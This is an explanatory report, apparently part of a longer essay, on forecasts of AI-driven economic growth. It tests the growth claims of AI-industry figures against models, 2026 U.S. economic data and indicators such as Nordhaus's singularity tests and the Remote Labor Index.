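In August 2026 the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Musk endorsed the post. Moll and Imas interpret it as growth of 100 percent a year, but the sentence they quote gives no doubling time. Two doublings over the decade would require growth of 15 percent a year, and three would require 23 percent. Growth of 100 percent a year would mean ten doublings, which would make the economy about a thousand times as large.

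Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the coming decade "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". He relied on the same mechanism as the growth models, in which AI automates both labor and research. He presented this growth only as a possibility, but the essay argues that the AI it depends on is coming soon.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a sequence of events more than a growth rate. AI automates AI research during 2027, becomes superintelligent, and then designs robots and the factories that build them, after which GDP growth becomes "stratospheric". That word is too vague to use in a growth model, but the mechanism can be modeled. It combines the research loop of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues with the robot factories of *The AI industrial explosion*, though *AI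 2027* allows very little time to rebuild the economy around them. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, questioned the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, about the forecast.

### What the numbers would require

The table gives rough estimates of what each growth rate requires, using two formulas from earlier sections. The second column is for an economy that is still automating, and assumes that automation supplies all of the growth, machines are plentiful and displaced workers can move. The third column is for an economy that has finished automating, and assumes 5 percent depreciation and no further progress in technology.

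| Growth per year | Share of remaining human work automated each year (σ = 0.5 / σ = 0.3) | Yearly output per dollar of machines under full automation (saving 50% / 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.7% / 6.5% | $0.30 / $0.60 |
| 15% | 6.7% / 9.3% | $0.40 / $0.80 |
| 20% | 8.7% / 12% | $0.50 / $1.00 |
| 30% | 12% / 17% | $0.70 / $1.40 |
| 100% | 29% / 38% | $2.10 / $4.20 |

Amodei's range would require three to seven times the rate of 1.7 percent a year that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the period since 1950. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent would require seven to ten times that rate, and doubling output every year would require about 20 times. The American economy now produces about 29 cents a year per dollar of capital, with a large contribution from human labor. For output to double every year after full automation, each dollar of machines would have to produce at least seven times as much, even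 if people saved half of their income.

Growing 15 percent in a single year is easier than sustaining that rate, but even in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario it takes about $66 trillion of extra capital. In his remarks to Patel, Amodei did the math in his head and guessed that the whole AI industry would be running about 300 gigawatts of computing by 2029, at a cost of $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt a year. Five years of spending at that rate would total $15 to $22 trillion worldwide, which is roughly what the Institute's *substantial* scenario requires for the United States alone, and growth in that scenario is about 5 percent. Double-digit growth by 2030 would therefore need far more capital than the chips and data centers he expects would provide. It might still come later, or if machines became much cheaper.

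Amodei puts more weight on science than on automation. With the Anthropic Institute's parameters, adding ten percentage points to the rate of technological progress would require a sevenfold jump in research effort. Keeping progress at that speed would then require research effort to grow by about a third every year. Human researchers could not supply that growth, but AI researchers conceivably could if laboratories and clinical trials don't hold them up, because their number can grow with computing power.

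Musk's claim of 4 percent growth for 2027 is much more modest. If output rises with AI use at the same ratio as in the substantial scenario, two extra percentage points of growth would require AI to take on nearly another 3 percent of the economy's work within the year. That addition is about twice the total share AI was doing in mid-2026. This would be fast, but it wouldn't require robots or an unprecedented amount of saving.

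### Why insiders expect more than economists

Commercial interest may motivate these growth predictions. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that Anthropic was telling investors in August 2026 that its total addressable market was worth $30 trillion, nearly the size of the American economy. A total addressable market is what a company could earn if it won every possible customer, and a figure that large makes sense only if AI can do most paid work. A chief executive who predicts 10 to 20 percent growth helps to promote that view of AI to investors.

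Still, people with nothing to sell hold similar views, including the philosopher who bet against Moll. Amodei's spending is also evidence of what he believes, because being wrong would cost him money. He told Patel that if Anthropic bought a trillion dollars a year of computing for 2027 and revenue arrived a year late, the company would go bankrupt, so it bought much less. Patel found this hard to reconcile with the prediction of geniuses in a data center within a year or two. Amodei's growth figure depends on both the technology and its adoption. He says he is confident about the first but unsure about the second, which would explain why he predicts rapid progress but limits spending.

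Moll and Imas think these claims come mainly from extrapolation. People at AI companies see their own work change month by month and assume the rest of the economy will follow. Anthropic's revenue shows how misleading this can be. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion is a tenfold rise for the company, but it adds only 0.3 percent to American GDP, even if every dollar is new output. The next tenfold rise, to $1 trillion, would add about 3 percent. (Customers may gain more than they pay, so revenue can understate the effect.) Amodei has said that revenue growth has to slow, but his prediction of trillions in revenue before 2030 could come true without double-digit GDP growth in any year. Moll and Imas also mention motivated reasoning and the seductive mathematics of growth theory, and the second seems to describe Aschenbrenner's case.

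Insiders may know more because they use systems that outsiders have not seen. This argument deserves real weight on capabilities, since company leaders' forecasts of AI progress have been more accurate than most, but their record on economic effects is weaker. In 2023 Amodei predicted that within three years an AI could pass for a well-educated person in an hour-long conversation, and Patel agrees that he was right. Patel had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work, but it didn't.

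Similarly, AI was writing at least 90 percent of the code in some parts of Anthropic by February 2026, but Amodei estimated that coding models made the company's work only 15 to 20 percent faster overall. This is a clear example of a weak link, where the tasks AI speeds up least limit the overall gain. That limit has been easing. Amodei put the gain at 5 percent half a year earlier, and by the autumn METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

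The strongest evidence against the inside-knowledge explanation is that Clark and Amodei helped found the same company and see the same models, yet Clark forecast growth of 3 to 5 percent and Amodei forecast 10 to 20 percent. In the Asterisk debate, even assuming that AI could do most human work, Tamay Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance, while his opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, gave it 10 to 20 percent.

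Economists rely on historical evidence that contains no example of machines replacing most labor. This could make them too cautious, though Clancy's 10 to 20 percent is not a dismissal. Even Daron Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is among the lowest, signed an open letter on AI's economic effects in July 2026, along with Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and more than 200 other economists, executives and researchers. According to Nolan, the signatories warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The Industrial Revolution took generations, and much of economists' disagreement with the insiders is about whether this transformation will take ten years.

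## Which data would show that a fast scenario has begun

Growth driven by AI should show up first in how much work people give to AI, then in investment, jobs and the division of income, and only later in GDP. Economists began looking for these signs before generative AI existed.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether better computers and software would soon make economic growth keep accelerating. In one simulation, labor is fixed and computers and software, which he calls information capital, improve by 10 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between this capital and labor is 1.25, capital's share of income climbs toward 100 percent and growth rises without limit, but only after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, growth in income per person falls toward zero.

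He derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, too uncertain to judge |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No. TFP growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
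| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No. The ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, but computers' part had shrunk recently |
| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year once capital receives 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent pace, it would reach that level around 2100.

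The first test is stricter than the later models require. In the Anthropic Institute model, tasks are hard to substitute for one another, yet growth reaches 15 percent because AI keeps taking over more of them. Extending past trends in a straight line would also miss an S-shaped rise in automation, because the curve is nearly flat at first.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates the exercise every month. The lab kept the tests for productivity, capital's share and information capital. It dropped two tests because the data are too hard to maintain, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could rise or fall. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, for example, the ratio rises by 18 percent by 2030. But in a fully automated economy where a dollar of machines yields a dollar of output a year, it would fall from about 3.5 today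 to 1.

The lab added interest rates, energy use and several other series, for a total of 12. In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation overall. It rated the evidence as strong in two series, mild in four and neutral in six, including output growth and both measures of productivity growth.

The lab rates evidence as "strong" by comparing the latest year of each series with the values that would have been likely if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A series that has climbed steadily since then can therefore count as strong evidence without having accelerated. Both series rated strong, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends that began long before generative AI.

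### The American economy in late 2026

The U.S. economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. But a chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows a rate of only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over 2 percent in each of the next two quarters. Over all four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.2 percent, almost exactly what the models assume without AI.

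Growth estimates also change considerably after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent in August (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026) and at 2.2 percent by October. It raised its third-quarter figure from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within a month. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because the bureau had new price data. So some of the increase in estimated growth reflects a new estimate of software prices.

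Investment in AI was clearly behind part of the quarter's growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey 2026) reports that, in the first estimate, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. GDP counts the construction of a data center as output, whether or not the data center ever raises productivity. Growth of this kind shows that companies expect AI to be productive. Evidence that AI is productive would be growth that continued after construction slowed, or faster productivity growth in industries that buy AI.

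Growth in output per hour remains within its recent range. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in the nonfarm business sector had risen 2.1 percent over a year, at the low end of growth rates from the previous two years. The Anthropic Institute's path without AI already includes growth of 1.67 percent a year in output per worker, a slightly different measure. New equipment can also raise output per hour without raising total factor productivity (TFP).

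The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was more optimistic in February. He estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and thought companies were starting to earn returns on their AI investments (Fortune, 2026). One reason to expect a productivity surge was that employers had added only 181,000 jobs that year while fourth-quarter growth appeared to be 3.7 percent. Brown's chart now puts growth in that quarter at 0.2 percent, which weakens the case considerably.

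Even a real acceleration could come from a small part of the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, find that software producers make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in its TFP growth after 2017. They warn that national figures on capital and income may mostly reflect a few companies that build AI. That makes Nordhaus's sixth test, productivity outside the computing industries, one of the more useful tests today.

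### Why 49.6 percent is not the models' labor share

The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Comparing this figure with the 60 percent in the models could lead a reader to conclude that labor's share had already fallen by ten points, about 70 percent of the way to the extreme scenario.

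The two figures measure different things. Gross domestic income includes taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes, which go to neither workers nor owners. Employee compensation leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. The models, by contrast, divide all income between labor and capital. Korinek and colleagues call their 60 percent a conventional value.

Suppose those taxes take 7 percent of income, and the self-employed receive another 7 percent, of which 60 percent is pay for their work. Labor's share is then (49.6 + 4.2) / 93, or about 58 percent. The tax and self-employment figures are round numbers for illustration, but the calculation shows that different definitions alone could explain most of the gap. Axios cites a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter without defining the measure.

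Changes in a single series can be compared over time. A record low is consistent with all three Anthropic Institute scenarios, and also with a decline that began decades before AI could have caused it.

### Measuring the inputs directly

Since the national totals reveal so little, it makes sense to look at the inputs to the Anthropic Institute model.

The Remote Labor Index is evidence about the affected share, which is the share of work that AI can do or speed up. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

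If AI could do 41.3 percent of all office and professional work, the affected share would be 0.413 × 0.624, or 26 percent of all work. That is between the modest and substantial values for 2030. This estimate is very rough. It may be too high, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and a clear end, while much office work depends on colleagues and unwritten knowledge. It may also be too low, because the affected share includes work that AI only speeds up, while an agent that finishes 90 percent of a project scores nothing.

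Surveys of firms help estimate the diffusion share, which is how much of that work people actually use AI for. The rise in adoption to 24.6 percent of American firms by October 2026 roughly fits the substantial scenario, but counting firms overstates use. Firms using AI in late 2025 employed 32 percent of workers, according to Korinek and colleagues, which is more than three times the model's starting diffusion share.

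Data on working hours are closer to the quantity used in the model. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. The corresponding quantity in the model is the affected share multiplied by the diffusion share, which is 1.4 percent in mid-2026. The reported share is higher because humans still do most of the work in an hour that involves AI. The growth rate is more comparable, but the reported figures are more than a year old.

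The best available data on the automation share come from Anthropic and show people delegating whole tasks in half to three quarters of their use of Claude. These figures cover only one company's customers, and a delegated conversation may be a small part of a job that a person still does. No regular survey measures the remaining AI input, the saving on each piece of work, across the whole economy.

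### Why the scenarios look alike until 2028

All three Anthropic Institute scenarios start from the same level of AI use in mid-2026, and their S-curves rise slowly at first. The table shows values calculated from the model's curves for the start of each year.

| Share of all work done with AI | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Substantial | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 12% |
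| Extreme | 2.6% | 7% | 17% | 30% |

At the start of 2027, the extreme and modest scenarios differ by one percentage point of all work. Their direct effects on productivity differ by about half a percent, which is how much the economy normally grows in three months. Ordinary swings in growth easily hide this difference.

Korinek and colleagues write that almost all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027, which is slightly too strong for the extreme scenario. By a rough calculation from their equations, GDP at the start of 2028 would be about 1 percent above the path without AI in the modest scenario, 2.5 percent above it in the substantial one and 6 percent above it in the extreme one. About four fifths of the eventual gap between the modest and extreme scenarios would develop later, but the extreme scenario's growth of roughly 6 percent during 2027 would be easy to see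 in the data.

Until then, as the economists point out, the small effects seen so far could mean either that AI's impact will stay modest or that a much larger change has just begun.

### What should appear first

Research inside AI companies would speed up before any of the signals below appeared, and METR has already measured such a speedup at Anthropic, but it is only weak evidence about adoption. The dates apply if the Anthropic Institute scenarios run on schedule, and the figures without another source are rough calculations from the model's equations.

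1. **AI use, by mid-2027.** The share of work done with AI triples within a year in the extreme scenario, doubles in the substantial one and rises by about a third in the modest one. Hours worked with AI would show this better than the number of firms using it.
2. **Investment and interest rates, during 2027.** The extreme scenario needs extra investment worth about a quarter of GDP that year, and the substantial one about 7 percent. If business investment is around 14 percent of GDP, growth at the third quarter's pace adds less than 2 percent of GDP in a year. Real interest rates should also rise, though heavy borrowing by AI companies could raise them too.
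3. **Jobs and wages, in 2027 and 2028.** Unemployment rises among office and professional workers while wages rise faster in construction, repair and other work that AI does not do. An ordinary recession would hurt both groups.
4. **Labor's share of income, by early 2028.** It falls by about three percentage points from mid-2026 in the extreme scenario and by less than one in the substantial scenario.
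5. **Productivity in industries that buy AI, by 2028.** Faster growth in TFP at insurers, hospitals and law firms would be much better evidence than the same growth at software companies.
6. **GDP growth over four full quarters, in 2028.** It reaches about 10 percent in the extreme scenario and 4 percent in the substantial one.

Something like the third signal may already be visible among young workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses payroll records from 25,000 firms. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people delegate whole tasks to AI.

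The cause of the fall in junior hiring is disputed. Researchers in Denmark found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI, and another study attributes the fall to remote work. Among workers of all ages, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is still growing by 1.1 percent a year. In the extreme scenario, employment in office and professional jobs falls by more than a fifth in three and a half years. To match that, the decline would have to spread well beyond people in their first jobs.

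### What would count against a fast scenario

A widening gap between what AI can do and how much people use it would be the clearest evidence against a fast scenario. If scores on the Remote Labor Index kept rising while the share of work done with AI grew by only a third by mid-2027, the modest scenario's rate of adoption would fit the data better. Two other signs would also count against a fast scenario: economic growth falling back to 2 percent once data center construction leveled off, or productivity continuing to accelerate only at the companies that make AI.

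Wage data can help show whether a fast scenario has begun, even if statisticians measure AI's output poorly. If programmers' and electricians' pay still moved together in 2028, AI would probably not be displacing office workers on the scale assumed in the extreme scenario.

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing, though an unrelated economic shock could obscure the early signals. Without such a shock, growth below 4 percent throughout 2027 would make the extreme scenario very unlikely on its published dates. It would not rule out the same sequence starting in 2030 or later, because an S-curve that begins late also looks flat in its first years.
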